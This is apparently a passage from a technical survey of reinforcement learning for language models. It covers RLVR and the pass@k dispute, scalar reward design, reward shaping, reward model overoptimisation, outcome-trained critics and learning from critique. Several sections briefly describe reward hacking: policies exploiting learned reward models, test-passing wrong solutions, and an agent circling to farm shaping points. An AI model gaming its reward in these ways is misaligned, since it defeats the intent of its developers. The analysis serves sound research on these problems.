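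A real model may be unable to represent this ideal, in which case training can only produce something like one of the last two rows. The balanced model is much closer to the ideal, but the one that mostly answers C succeeds 5 percentage points more often. The balanced model's divergence from the base model is 0.44, and the lopsided model's is 1.22. By the formula, the lopsided model scores higher once β falls below about 0.064, so under a weak penalty a small gain in success can outweigh a large loss of variety.

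Dymetman demonstrates the effect with a tiny model that writes sequences of three digits, each 0, 1 or 2. A sequence is correct if its first and last digits match, as they do in nine of the 27 possible sequences. The model chooses each digit based only on the one before, so it has no record of the first digit when it chooses the third, and it can succeed reliably only by repeating itself. With β at 0.2, it put 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222. With β at 0.1, it put 97% on 000 alone. Other settings of the same model would have stayed much closer to the ideal, but with far lower success rates. Dymetman presents the extension to large language models as a qualitative prediction rather than a proof.

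Sampling has the same effect. Chen and colleagues explain that a model finds its more likely solutions more often, so training reinforces them more often and makes them even more likely. In Wang and colleagues' planning experiments, variety kept falling even after the model solved every training task. They used the simple policy gradient without a baseline, which still changes the weights after each success. GRPO would have stopped updating the weights at that point, because every group would have contained only successes.

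Evidence on whether the KL penalty protects variety is mixed. Wang and colleagues found that it did, but that it also reduced accuracy somewhat. Tang and colleagues saw a 104-billion-parameter model trained without the penalty lose its variety until its reward crashed. But in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that a small penalty left the first-try success rate about the same and made success within 128 attempts much less likely.

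### Does RLVR add abilities or concentrate existing ones?

Yue and colleagues started a dispute over what RLVR teaches. They compared models before and after RLVR in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, and measured pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On one set of university-level science and mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained counterpart.

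They concluded that RLVR makes a model find its existing solutions more reliably without giving it new ones. The base models could also solve almost all the problems that the trained models solved. They also assigned high probability to the trained models' reasoning, although this check covered only two problems. By contrast, a model that learned from a stronger model's written solutions solved more problems than its base model at every k.

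A model with hundreds of attempts at a numerical answer may guess it correctly, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest school maths problems that the base model had solved. For 24 of 25 problems, at least one attempt contained correct reasoning. The same pattern appeared in programming, where tests are much harder to pass by guessing.

Other researchers replied that pass@k was the wrong measure or that the models had trained for too short a time. In *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, Yang (2026) asked whether the curves really cross and retested nine publicly available trained models, including four that Yue and colleagues had used. Only one model showed a statistically supported crossover, and that support disappeared after a correction for the number of tests. This doesn't rule out crossovers, because the tests often had little chance of detecting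 small losses.

Yang also found that the limit on answer length could create or hide a crossover. Base models tend to ramble, so a tight limit cuts off more of their answers and makes training look better than it is. One trained model showed no crossover with a limit of 8,000 tokens and a clear one with 32,000.

To test this, Yang gave four trained models and their base models 128 attempts at each of 1,060 competition problems, with the longer limit.

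| Trained model | Lead over base model with 1 attempt (points) | Lead with 128 attempts (points) | Supported crossover? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | +7.6 | −2.0 | Yes |
| ProRL-1.5B | +11.4 | −2.1 | Yes |
| AceReason-7B | +5.3 | +0.8 | No |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | +3.7 | −0.1 | No |

Therefore, some but not all models lose coverage, and the loss is small compared with the gain on the first attempt. ProRL-1.5B was trained for an unusually long time and still shows the crossover, which is evidence against the idea that more training would remove the problem.

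On average, training improved the models' results on hard problems. The losses came from the 2% to 3% of problems on which a trained model settled on one wrong answer. The base model of ProRL-1.5B solved each of two problems from the same competition in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, the model solved one 105 times and never solved the other. Trained models still failed on most problems like the second when Yang gave them the opening of a correct solution.

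Training on a success bit can make a model worse at some problems, because a rare correct answer may never appear in a small group of attempts. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that the model can commit to a wrong approach before it has sampled the right one. The paper therefore predicts that the losses will fall mainly on problems the base model solves only occasionally. Training on other problems also has an effect, because it changes the same weights.

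Liu formalizes this sharing by proving that when each approach is the only way to solve some problems, any gain in first-try success must make some problem harder for the model. For example, suppose 70% of problems can be solved only with algebra and 30% only by drawing a diagram, and the model picks each approach half the time. It solves 50% of problems on the first try. If training moves it to 80% algebra, it solves 62% on the first try. But the share it solves within three attempts falls from 88% to 84%, because it now tries diagrams so rarely.

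Liu concludes from this that RLVR cannot widen the range of problems a model can solve. That conclusion goes too far, because the theorem assumes a fixed list of approaches and so excludes the possibility that training produces a new one. Liu also shows that a model can improve on some problems without getting worse on others if one approach works at least as well as the rest on every problem.

Chen and colleagues found that during ordinary RLVR, their model began to solve some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but stopped solving a larger number that the base model could solve. Some of these gains may not be new abilities, since a model with a 0.2% chance of success on each attempt has a 60% chance of failing 256 times in a row.

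Much of the loss came from training for too long. Between the fifth and twentieth pass through the training problems, first-try success on two harder sets of problems rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while success within 256 attempts fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. When Chen and colleagues updated the model only on problems it had just failed in all eight attempts, success within 256 attempts rose above the base model's. The model would have learned nothing from those failures under GRPO, but their method penalised each one directly.

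The trillion-parameter experiment also suggests that both sides are partly right. Tang and colleagues describe an early "discovery" phase, when the model learned to solve a wider range of problems, followed by a long "sharpening" phase, when it became more reliable within that range.

*What Broke & Why* (November 2026) nevertheless calls its result decisive evidence that RLVR only sharpens. In its test of a 14-billion-parameter model, first-try success rose by 2.1 points, while the share of problems solved within 64 attempts fell from 66.7% to 63.3%. Those shares match 20 and 19 problems out of 30, so the fall may be a single problem.

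The trade is usually good for an agent that gets one try. It is worse for a system that can make hundreds of attempts and has a reliable verifier to pick out a success, because such a system benefits from rare solutions.

### What RLVR has achieved in mathematics and code

RLVR is now standard in training models to reason. Even Yue and colleagues call it the key driver of the gains in mathematics and programming that began with reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1.

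Tang and colleagues provide the clearest recent measure of how well training on a success bit can work in mathematics. They started from a base model that rarely reasoned step by step and gave it no human-written solutions. In the first stage of training, they rewarded the model only for correct final answers and for using the required format. After that stage, it solved 84.2% of the problems on the first try on the 2026 AIME, a competition for strong American high-school students. A version with a tenth as many parameters solved 65.3%.

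The trillion-parameter model then trained on shortened versions of its own correct solutions and went through more RLVR, which brought its score to 92.5%. The general-purpose models GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 98.3% and 95.7% in the same competition, but their developers combine many training methods, so those scores don't isolate the effect of success bits.

Yue and colleagues found that training with unit tests as the verifier raised first-try success on all three of their programming benchmarks. One of their models trained on 12,000 self-contained problems, each with a single answer to submit. These problems are much simpler than an agent's work in a large codebase.

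Most of the models in the pass@k dispute have between 1.5 billion and 32 billion parameters. Their curves show what can go wrong when a model trains on success bits, but they don't establish a limit on what the much larger models that lead in mathematics and code can learn this way.

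## When is a scalar reward hard to design, and can one be derived from outcomes?

When every attempt in a group fails, a score finer than pass or fail could still rank them, so the model could learn from them. Such a score is easy to write for ALFWorld's chores, where a program can count the goal conditions met. For other tasks, the designer has to assign numbers to qualities that people have no agreed way to compare, or score a step before knowing how it will affect the outcome.

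### Goals with no agreed exchange rate

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an autonomous taxi that should balance safety, timeliness and energy use. A single reward has to specify how much of one is worth giving up for another. Suppose a cautious taxi takes 30 minutes per trip and crashes once in a million trips, while a faster one takes 25 minutes and crashes twice in a million. If the reward subtracts one point per minute, the faster taxi scores higher on average unless a crash subtracts more than 5 million points, equivalent to about nine and a half years of travel time. Any reward the designers write will imply a figure for a crash, and few designers could defend a particular one.

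A designer can use a success bit instead, setting a pass mark for each goal and awarding 1 only if the attempt meets them all. The designer still has to choose the pass marks, and an attempt that narrowly misses one gets the same 0 as an attempt that misses them all by a wide margin.

*Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that a scalar reward also hides what is wrong with a response. One critique might call a response correct but redundant, and another might call a different response compact but full of typos. Both critiques could become a reward of 0.8. If the user likes the two responses equally, the equal scores rank them correctly, but they don't show that the first needs cutting and the second needs proofreading.

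Another objection is that rewards are easier to earn on simple maths problems than on hard programming tasks, which can bias training on a mixture of tasks. GRPO avoids much of this problem because doubling every reward for one task, or adding 10 to each, leaves that task's standardised advantages unchanged.

### When does a single number suffice?

The reward hypothesis, which the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed, holds that any goal can be treated as maximising the expected sum of a scalar reward. Bowling and colleagues worked out what a designer's preferences must be like for this to be true. Four of their five conditions come from the standard theory of rational choice:

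- The designer can compare any two outcomes, even if only to be indifferent between them.
- The preferences contain no cycles.
- Mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportions, doesn't reverse the preference between them.
- If A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

Under the fifth condition, adding the same step before two possible futures can weaken the preference between them, by a factor that depends only on that step, but cannot reverse it. A reward that depends only on the latest step exists if and only if all five conditions hold.

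Ordinary-sounding instructions can break these conditions. Suppose a designer wants an earlier arrival but would not accept any risk of a crash, however small, to get it. This preference breaks the fourth condition, because any gamble between arriving early and crashing is worse than arriving on time.

Hard limits can break the third. Suppose the instruction is to be as fast as possible while averaging no more than two crashes per million trips. A slow driving style with one crash per million is then better than a fast style with three, which is over the limit. If the taxi instead uses one of these styles on half its trips and a crash-free route on the rest, the averages become 0.5 and 1.5. Both are within the limit, so the mixture with the fast style is now better.

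Researchers disagree about whether such cases show a problem with scalar rewards or with the preferences. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) argues that agents with several objectives need more than one number. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that a scalar reward rules out goals that cannot be compared with each other, and recommends being open to other ways of describing goals. Bowling and colleagues take neither side and instead give the conditions under which a scalar reward is enough.

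A binary success signal is also a scalar reward and has the same limits, so none of this is a reason to prefer it to a finer score.

### Tasks that depend on what came before

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) studies Markov rewards, which depend only on the current situation, the action taken and the situation that follows. No Markov reward can express the task of always moving in the same direction around a grid, whichever direction that is. Going north from a given square is right for an agent that has been going north and wrong for one that has been going east, but a Markov reward has to be the same for both.

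A simple example is an agent that moves between two rooms, each with a red and a blue button, and has to press a different colour in each. It can press red in the first room and blue in the second, or the reverse. If both earn the maximum reward, then red must be a best choice in each room, and so must blue. Pressing red in both rooms therefore also earns the maximum, although it fails the task.

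Abel and colleagues also give an efficient procedure that finds a suitable reward in a small, fully known environment or shows that none exists. They tried it on random tasks, and in nearly every setting there were some that no reward could express. A task may also have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them, so a designer who doesn't know which house the agent will work in may be unable to write a suitable reward. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) later derived exact conditions for when a reward can express three further kinds of task, including multi-objective and risk-sensitive ones.

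Recording the earlier button press as part of the situation solves the two-room case. Language-model agents usually have this information already, because the prompt contains the attempt so far. A verifier that reads the whole attempt can easily check whether the agent kept to one direction. The formal limit therefore matters mainly for step rewards that a program computes from a snapshot, such as the current state of a code repository.

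### Partial credit that changes the best behaviour

Giving points for progress can make the wrong behaviour earn the most reward. Klassen (2016), in lecture slides on reward shaping, describes an agent that was supposed to ride a simulated bicycle to a destination. It earned points for getting closer but lost none for moving away, so it learned to ride in circles. The same could happen in the mug task if the agent earned half a point each time it picked up the mug. Picking it up and putting it down ten times would earn 5 points, while picking it up once and finishing the task would earn only 1.5.

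Adding rewards to guide learning is called reward shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, found a form of shaping that never changes which behaviour is best. The designer gives every situation s a potential Φ(s), a number for how promising it is. Moving from s to s′ then earns the bonus

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where γ, the discount factor, sets how much a reward loses in value with each step of delay. Suppose γ is 1, and the potential is 0.5 when the agent is holding the mug and 0 otherwise. Picking up the mug earns 0.5 and putting it down costs 0.5, so repeating the two earns nothing.

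Over a whole attempt of T steps, the intermediate potentials cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t F(s_t,s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

If every attempt ends with a potential of 0, the bonuses add the same amount to every attempt that starts in the same place, so the best behaviour stays the best. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of added reward can make a worse behaviour optimal, unless the designer knows more about the environment. (Rescaling the whole reward is harmless.)

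Potential-based shaping helps only algorithms that give each step its own credit. GRPO in its usual form uses only an attempt's total reward, and the shaping rewards cancel out in that total. If eight attempts all fail, but three got as far as holding the mug, all eight still get the same total and GRPO learns nothing from them. Letting the agent keep its half point at the end would give those three a higher total, but it would also bring back the drawback of ordinary partial credit.

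Ng and colleagues reported that potential-based shaping substantially reduced learning time, but *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* found that it sped up learning only slightly on a humanoid robot. Its main advantage there was that the size of the bonuses mattered much less than with ordinary shaping.

### Steps that look unproductive

Shaping requires someone to rate how promising each situation is, which is hard when the agent is still exploring. *Utilizing and Calibrating Hindsight Process Rewards via Reinforcement with Mutual Information Self-Evaluation* (Yao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a text game in which the agent cooks a meal. The game gives points for chopping the tomato with the knife but none for reading the cookbook or picking up the knife, though the agent needs to do both.

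A designer could add points for these two actions, but many exploratory steps have no fixed value. Opening a drawer to look for a lamp may be sensible even if the drawer is empty. Whether the step was good depends on what the agent knew at the time, so labelling it right or wrong by what the agent found would penalize reasonable searches.

Yao and colleagues had the model look back over each attempt and mark every action as good or bad. These judgements were biased. The model marked 81% of its inventory checks, in which it looked at the list of items it was carrying, as good. When they trained it on the judgements without correction, inventory checks grew to 24% of its actions.

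Their remedy is an extra reward for judging accurately. It depends on how close the model's average rating of its own actions is to the share of the available points that the attempt earned, and is highest when the two differ by at most 0.1. This discourages a model from approving every action in an attempt that scored badly. But the reward depends only on the average rating, so a model could still praise the wrong actions if the average was about right.

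On unseen cooking tasks, Llama-3-8B scored 17.2% before training and 24.5% after PPO training on the game's own points. Adding step rewards from the uncorrected judgements raised the score to 25.6%, and using the corrected judgements instead raised it to 28.9%. In this comparison, even the biased step rewards helped slightly, but correcting them helped more.

### Learned reward models under heavy optimisation

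A language model trained against a reward model may find responses that the reward model likes and people don't.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this with a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges, because human judgements were too expensive to collect in the quantity they needed. They treated this model's scores as true quality and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of its comparisons between pairs of responses. They then optimised a language model against a small reward model and tracked its scores from both the small model and the 6-billion-parameter one.

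The small model's score kept rising, but the true score rose and then fell. The simplest way to optimise is best-of-n sampling, in which a program generates n responses and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. For this method, the true score follows

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d),$$

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, and α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. The true score peaks at d = α/2β, and at twice that distance the whole gain is gone. Gao and colleagues fitted the formula using up to 1,000 responses per prompt and correctly predicted the results for 60,000. For reinforcement learning, the formula is d(α − β log d), which also rises and then falls.

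Larger reward models and more comparisons delayed the decline. A KL penalty had only the same effect as stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same problem in methods that train directly on preferences without a separate reward model, and nearly the same curve fits their results.

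Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, ask how far it is worth optimising for a given amount of preference data. In their simplified model, no method can improve true quality by more than

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where σ is the spread of quality among possible responses, K is the allowed KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation cannot raise the ceiling and may lower true quality.

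Because of the logarithm, extra data raises the ceiling very slowly. With p equal to 1, going from 1,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by about a third. The predicted pattern explained 97% to 99% of the variation when Aouad and colleagues tested it with a 70-billion-parameter model as the judge and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The judge was again a model, so the experiments don't show how quickly optimisation would go wrong when judged by real people's preferences.

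DeepSeek-R1 used rule-based rewards for mathematics and code, mainly to avoid this kind of exploitation. The rules checked whether the final answer matched, whether the code passed its tests and whether the output had the required format. Learned reward models could be exploited in large-scale training, and retraining them took extra computing power and complicated the process. DeepSeek-R1 still used them for open-ended requests, where no such rule was available. Rules avoid the errors of a learned scorer, but they can still reward wrong solutions that pass the tests.

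### Users whose verdicts are late, rare and noisy

An agent's users know best whether it helped, but they seldom report it in a usable form. Luo and colleagues give the example of a user who replies, "I'm not sure, maybe try again?" Any number assigned to that reply would be arbitrary.

In *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 38,241 conversations between users and OpenHands, a coding agent, and split them into 151,837 segments. Each segment runs from a user's request to the point where the agent declares the work finished. They could link only 6% of segments to a pull request, a proposed change to a codebase, whose acceptance or rejection they knew.

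Even these verdicts are unreliable, because several conversations may contribute to one pull request and a user may repair the agent's code before it is accepted. Wang and colleagues therefore also measured code survival, the share of a segment's lines that remain in the final accepted change. If an agent writes 100 lines and 60 remain, the segment scores 0.6. This assigns credit more precisely, but it was available for only 4% of segments. It is also imperfect, because a team may delete correct code when its plans change, or keep code with a bug nobody has noticed.

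Benchmark verdicts are plentiful but were a poor substitute for real-world outcomes. Wang and colleagues trained a critic, a model that predicts whether a segment succeeded, using only attempts scored by unit tests. It ranked a real success above a real failure 45% of the time when success was defined by code survival and 48% when it was defined by acceptance, while guessing would get 50%. A critic also trained on real conversations reached 69% on code survival.

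### Do rubrics make a score more reliable?

A rubric splits quality into items that a judge can check one by one. This makes each judgement easier, but combining them into one reward requires weights. Soft-SVeRL, the checklist method mentioned earlier, averages them, so missing a trivial requirement lowers the reward as much as missing an essential one.

Wang and colleagues instead used a rubric to create extra training data for their critic. Its 24 items include misunderstanding the user, testing too little, and a frustrated reply from the user. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 labelled every segment without seeing the outcome, and the critic learned to predict both these labels and the few known outcomes. Every segment could then contribute to training, including the 96% without a survival score.

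The labels predicted failure on benchmarks. Segments that o3 marked for problems such as incomplete work, too little testing or too little debugging passed their unit tests 15 to 21 percentage points less often. With real users, the links were weaker and fewer were statistically significant. The clearest was for requests to undo the agent's work, where the rate of code survival was 13 points lower. These comparisons test whether the labels track outcomes, but not whether a person would have assigned the same labels.

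The rubric's effect on the critic also depended on what the critic was learning to predict. Adding the rubric raised its score for ranking real segments from 65% to 69% when the target was code survival, but lowered it from 64% to 58% when the target was acceptance of the pull request.

The strongest results came from choosing among finished attempts. Wang and colleagues used eight attempts at each of the 500 real software issues in SWE-bench Verified, four by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and four by Claude Opus 4.5. On the 148 tasks where some attempts succeeded and others failed, the critic chose a successful attempt 73.8% of the time, compared with 57.9% for a random choice. Without the rubric, a critic trained on code survival chose correctly 63.6% of the time.

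That gain of 15.9 points applies only to tasks where the choice matters, and is about 4.7 points when averaged over all 500 tasks. Much of it may come from telling the two models' work apart. Choosing among four attempts gained 14.8 points when they came from the mixed pool, but only 3.9 when they all came from Sonnet and 2.6 when they all came from Opus.

Stopping at the first attempt that the critic scores above a threshold can also save computing time. On the same 148 tasks, this needed 1.35 attempts on average, 83% fewer than always making eight, and beat random choice by 17.7 points. However, the same procedure gained 12.9 points with the critic trained only on benchmark data, even though that critic did worse than chance when choosing among eight attempts. The gain from early stopping therefore doesn't directly measure how well a critic scores attempts.

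Wang and colleagues also used the critic to choose examples for training an agent. It solved 239 of the 500 tasks, up from 233 before training, a difference that could easily be chance. Training on segments whose code had survived in full brought the total to 252, so real outcomes, where available, were more useful than the critic's predictions.

### Turning outcomes into step rewards

A critic can also estimate, after each step of an attempt, the probability that the agent will eventually succeed. Developers train it to predict the final verdict from partial attempts, so they don't need to label individual steps. The reward for each step is the change it causes in the critic's estimate.

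Suppose the critic predicts a 0.5 chance of success before the mug agent picks up the mug and 0.6 afterwards. The agent then leaves desk 1, where the lamp is, and the prediction drops to 0.1. It finds no lamp at desk 2, and the attempt ends with a verdict of 0. The three changes are +0.1, −0.5 and −0.1, so leaving desk 1 gets most of the blame. The changes add up to −0.5, which is the final verdict minus the initial prediction. Using these changes as rewards is potential-based shaping with the predicted chance of success as the potential, except that the last step uses the actual verdict instead of a prediction.

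The step rewards differ even though the attempt failed. GRPO learns nothing from a group of eight failures, but with these step rewards the model could still learn from such a group, provided the critic has learned from successes elsewhere.

The weak point is the accuracy of the predictions. Liu, Kai and colleagues (2026), in *From Outcomes to Steps*, tested ordinary PPO's critic, which predicts future reward rather than the chance of success. They tried different actions from the same point in a task and continued from each several times to see which did better. For actions far from the end of the task, the critic ranked the alternatives little better than chance.

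Their method, SCALE, adds a success prediction to this critic. It also blends each change with the later ones, so that a single bad prediction matters less. If p_t is the prediction before step t, the credit for that step is

$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} \lambda^l\,(p_{t+l+1} - p_{t+l}),$$

where λ is between 0 and 1 and the final prediction is replaced by the verdict. At λ = 0, only the immediate change counts. At λ = 1, the credit is the verdict minus the prediction before the step. For the mug attempt, this gives:

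| Step | Prediction before and after | λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks up the mug | 0.5 → 0.6 | +0.1 | −0.175 | −0.5 |
| Goes to desk 2 | 0.6 → 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.55 | −0.6 |
| Fails to find a lamp | 0.1 → 0 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

When λ is above about 0.19, picking up the mug gets negative credit because of the mistake that followed. This averages out over many attempts, because the step also gets credit when the agent later succeeds. A low λ makes the credit from a single attempt less noisy but relies more on the critic.

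When Liu and colleagues compared versions of SCALE on BFCL-v4, a test of how well an agent calls software functions, using only the critic's immediate changes worked worse than giving no credit for changes in predicted success. The full method scored 51.75%, the version without this credit scored 46.25%, and the version that used only immediate changes, as in the calculation of +0.1, −0.5 and −0.1, scored 39.75%.

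SCALE also reduces the weight of this credit when the critic is unreliable. The weight is the product of two measures. The first compares the critic's mean squared error with that of a constant guess at the average success rate. If half the attempts succeed, the constant guess has an error of 0.25, so a critic with an error of 0.15 gets 1 − 0.15/0.25 = 0.4. The second measure is also 0.4 if the critic is neither too optimistic nor too pessimistic on average, which makes the final weight 0.16. If every attempt in a training batch fails, the weight falls to zero, so the success credit can't help a model that fails every task.

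The main tests used the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on simulated chores, science experiments and shopping. The table includes BEACON, the strongest competing method, which guides training with milestones within each task.

| Success rate (%) | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexion, weights unchanged | 42.7 | 11.7 | 28.8 |
| GRPO | 77.6 | 49.1 | 66.1 |
| PPO | 80.4 | 24.0 | 68.7 |
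| BEACON | 94.5 | 64.3 | 79.7 |
| SCALE | 97.4 | 66.5 | 83.8 |

SCALE beat the two standard algorithms by a wide margin, but it beat BEACON by only 2 to 4 points. Its advantage over PPO can't all come from predicting success. When Liu and colleagues removed the success prediction entirely, the score on BFCL-v4 was 43.25%, still 7 points above ordinary PPO. Other differences between the two set-ups therefore seem to account for nearly half of the gain on that benchmark.

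Exploratory steps remain the hardest to score. Liu and colleagues prove that SCALE's credit ranks two actions correctly on average if their true chances of success differ by more than twice the critic's largest error. Leaving the lamp behind may lower the chance of success by 50 percentage points, which even a rough critic can detect. But if an exploratory step such as opening a drawer raises the chance from 50% to 52%, the proof guarantees a correct ranking only if the critic's error is always below 1 point.

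## How much more can a critique tell a learner than a success bit?

SCALE needed a critic trained on many finished attempts to estimate which step had made an attempt fail. A person who knows the answer can point to the step. In *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, Xu, Nie and colleagues (2026) work out how much faster a learner can improve with this kind of feedback than with a success bit.

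### A learner that never sees its score

Xu and colleagues study a learner that picks an action, such as a complete solution to a problem, and then reads some text about it. The action also has a reward between 0 and 1, which stays hidden from the learner. They measure performance by regret, the total reward the learner loses compared with always taking the best action.

The learner connects the text to the hidden reward by considering hypotheses, each of which describes the task fully enough to determine the reward of every action and the feedback on it. For a film recommender, one hypothesis might be that the user enjoys fantasy films made this century. A "hypothesis verifier" then compares each hypothesis with the text and returns 0 if they are consistent and a penalty if they are not. It only rules out hypotheses that the text contradicts, whereas the verifiers discussed so far judge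 whether an attempt succeeded.

Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0, 0.1 or 0.5, and the learner bets on heads. The reply "match" rules out 0, but "miss" rules out nothing, because the coin can land tails at any of these probabilities. If the reply adds that the coin seems to favour tails, the learner can rule out 0.5.

### The transfer eluder dimension

Xu and colleagues measure how hard a task is by its transfer eluder dimension. Roughly, this is the longest possible run of attempts in which the reward of each new attempt is still uncertain after the learner has read the feedback on all the earlier ones.

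Formally, let r_η(a) be the reward of action a under hypothesis η. Suppose that η′ is the true hypothesis, and let D(a; η, η′) be the average penalty that η gets from the feedback on a, minus the lowest average penalty that any hypothesis could get. Action a is ε-dependent on earlier actions a₁, …, aₙ if every pair of hypotheses η and η′ that satisfies

$$D(a_1;\eta,\eta')+\dots+D(a_n;\eta,\eta')\le\epsilon^2$$

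also satisfies |r_η(a) − r_η′(a)| ≤ ε. In words, if the earlier feedback can't tell two hypotheses apart, they must nearly agree about the reward of a. The dimension is the length of the longest sequence in which no action depends on those before it, for some tolerance of at least ε.

Xu and colleagues apply this to a solution with several reasoning steps. Suppose there are five steps, each with ten options, only one of which is right. The reward is 1 if all five choices are right and 0 otherwise, so only one of the 100,000 possible solutions succeeds.

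With a success bit, each failure rules out a single solution. The run of uncertain attempts can be as long as the whole list.

If the feedback gives the position of the first error, each failure rules out one option at that step. Any later attempt that repeats this option will fail, so it can't extend the run. Each step can therefore contribute at most ten attempts, for a total of at most 50.

If the feedback also gives the right option for that step, the learner doesn't have to search for it. After each attempt, the learner knows the right option for at least one more step, so the run has at most five attempts. A full demonstration shows the right option for every step at once.

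| Feedback on a failed attempt | Order of growth (S options, L steps) | With S = 10, L = 5 | Most failures before success | Average bits in the first reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success bit | S^L | 100,000 | 99,999 | 0.0002 |
| Position of the first error | S × L | 50 | 45 | 0.5 |
| Correction of the first error | L | 5 | 5 | 3.7 |
| Full demonstration | 1 | 1 | 1 | 16.6 |

The orders of growth show how difficulty increases with the size of the problem, not exact counts. A sixth step would multiply the figure for the success bit by ten, but add only ten to the figure for the position of the first error. The last two columns assume a learner that starts with no idea which options are right and never repeats one it has ruled out.

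The position of the first error carries only half a bit of information on average, yet it cuts the worst case from 99,999 failures to 45. The success bit carries little information here because it is almost always 0.

### How much of the gain depends on words?

The position of an error is a number, so the first big improvement in the table doesn't need language. A scalar reward that counted the correct steps would give the same worst case, 46 attempts, as the position of the first error, because the learner could change one step at a time and watch whether the count rose or fell.

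*Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* (2025) reaches a similar result for verdicts on parts of an attempt. When each of m segments gets one binary verdict, the bounds on regret contain the factor exp(H·r_max/(2m)), where H is the number of steps and r_max is the largest reward per step. For 20 steps with rewards of up to 1, this factor is about 22,000 with one segment and about 7 with five segments. When the learner sees the summed numerical reward of each segment, more segments barely help.

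An ordinary reward scores only what the learner did, while a correction identifies an option the learner hasn't tried. This is the better argument for critique over scalar rewards, but it applies only if the critic knows what the learner should have done.

The example also exaggerates how badly a language model would do with a success bit. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time, independently, solves the problem in 33% of attempts. It would need about three attempts on average with the success bit and two with corrections. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that learning from outcomes alone is almost as efficient as learning from step rewards under some conditions and exponentially less efficient under others.

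### What the guarantee assumes

Xu and colleagues prove that learning from text is no harder than learning from the reward if the text lets the learner tell apart any two hypotheses that predict different rewards. A critique that praises a solution's layout without implying whether the solution is correct doesn't meet this condition. If the text is random, the dimension they use to measure difficulty is infinite.

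The guarantee also requires that:

- the set of hypotheses contains the true one, and the learner can work out the reward of any action under any hypothesis;
- the learner can interpret the feedback well enough to see which hypotheses it contradicts;
- the feedback is unbiased, meaning that the true hypothesis fits it at least as well as any other on average.

If the learner's hypotheses don't include the true one, it can at best settle on a wrong one that predicts similar rewards. If it can't interpret the feedback, even a perfect correction doesn't help. Occasional mistakes by the critic average out, but consistent ones can make a critique worse than none. Suppose a critic always blames step 2 when the first error is at step 3. A learner that trusts this critic will discard the right option for step 2 and may never find the solution, though it would eventually find it with only a success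 bit.

The dimension can also overstate how hard learning is. If the feedback identifies the best action but gives no information about the other actions' rewards, the dimension can be infinite even though the learner only has to follow the advice.

### HELiX on Battleship and Minesweeper

HELiX, the algorithm that Xu and colleagues built on this theory, keeps every hypothesis that fits the feedback so far. If one action is best under all of them, it takes that action. Otherwise, it acts on the hypothesis that predicts the highest reward, which either yields a high reward or produces evidence against the hypothesis. Over T attempts, its regret grows no faster than about T^(3/4) times the square root of the dimension, so its average regret per attempt shrinks towards zero.

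A language model can't list every hypothesis, so the practical version has Claude 3.5 Sonnet propose three, each with an action. The model then scores every action under every hypothesis. If one action scores highest under all three, the agent takes it. Otherwise, it takes the action with the highest single score.

Xu and colleagues tested this on 20 Battleship maps, where the agent had 20 turns to sink three hidden ships, and on Minesweeper, where it had 20 turns to uncover all the safe squares. The agent saw hits, misses and the board but not its score, which in Battleship included half a point for hitting a ship without sinking it. HELiX earned more than a baseline that reasoned through one hypothesis at a time, by a large margin in Minesweeper. It also used about 4 times as many tokens in Battleship (2.8 million against 0.7 million) and 3.7 times as many in Minesweeper. A version of HELiX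 that always explored, even when the hypotheses agreed, earned less and used more tokens.

In a hand check of ten Battleship games, the model's proposals included the true hypothesis at about 96% of steps. But not all the proposals were sensible. One printed example was to look for a two-cell ship, although the game's ships occupy three, four and five cells.

Both agents read the same feedback, so these games test a way of using feedback, not whether a critique is better than a success bit. Xu and colleagues also didn't give the baseline as many tokens as the other agent. It could have used the extra tokens to choose among several proposed moves.

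### Critique that adds information

In the five-step example, the critic knows the right solution. An agent that reflects on its own failure does not. Let W be the unknown fact that matters, such as which option is right at step 3. Let X be the record of the attempt with its verdict, M the knowledge in the model's weights, and Z the critique. If the model writes Z from X and M alone, then

$$I(W;Z\mid X,M)=0.$$

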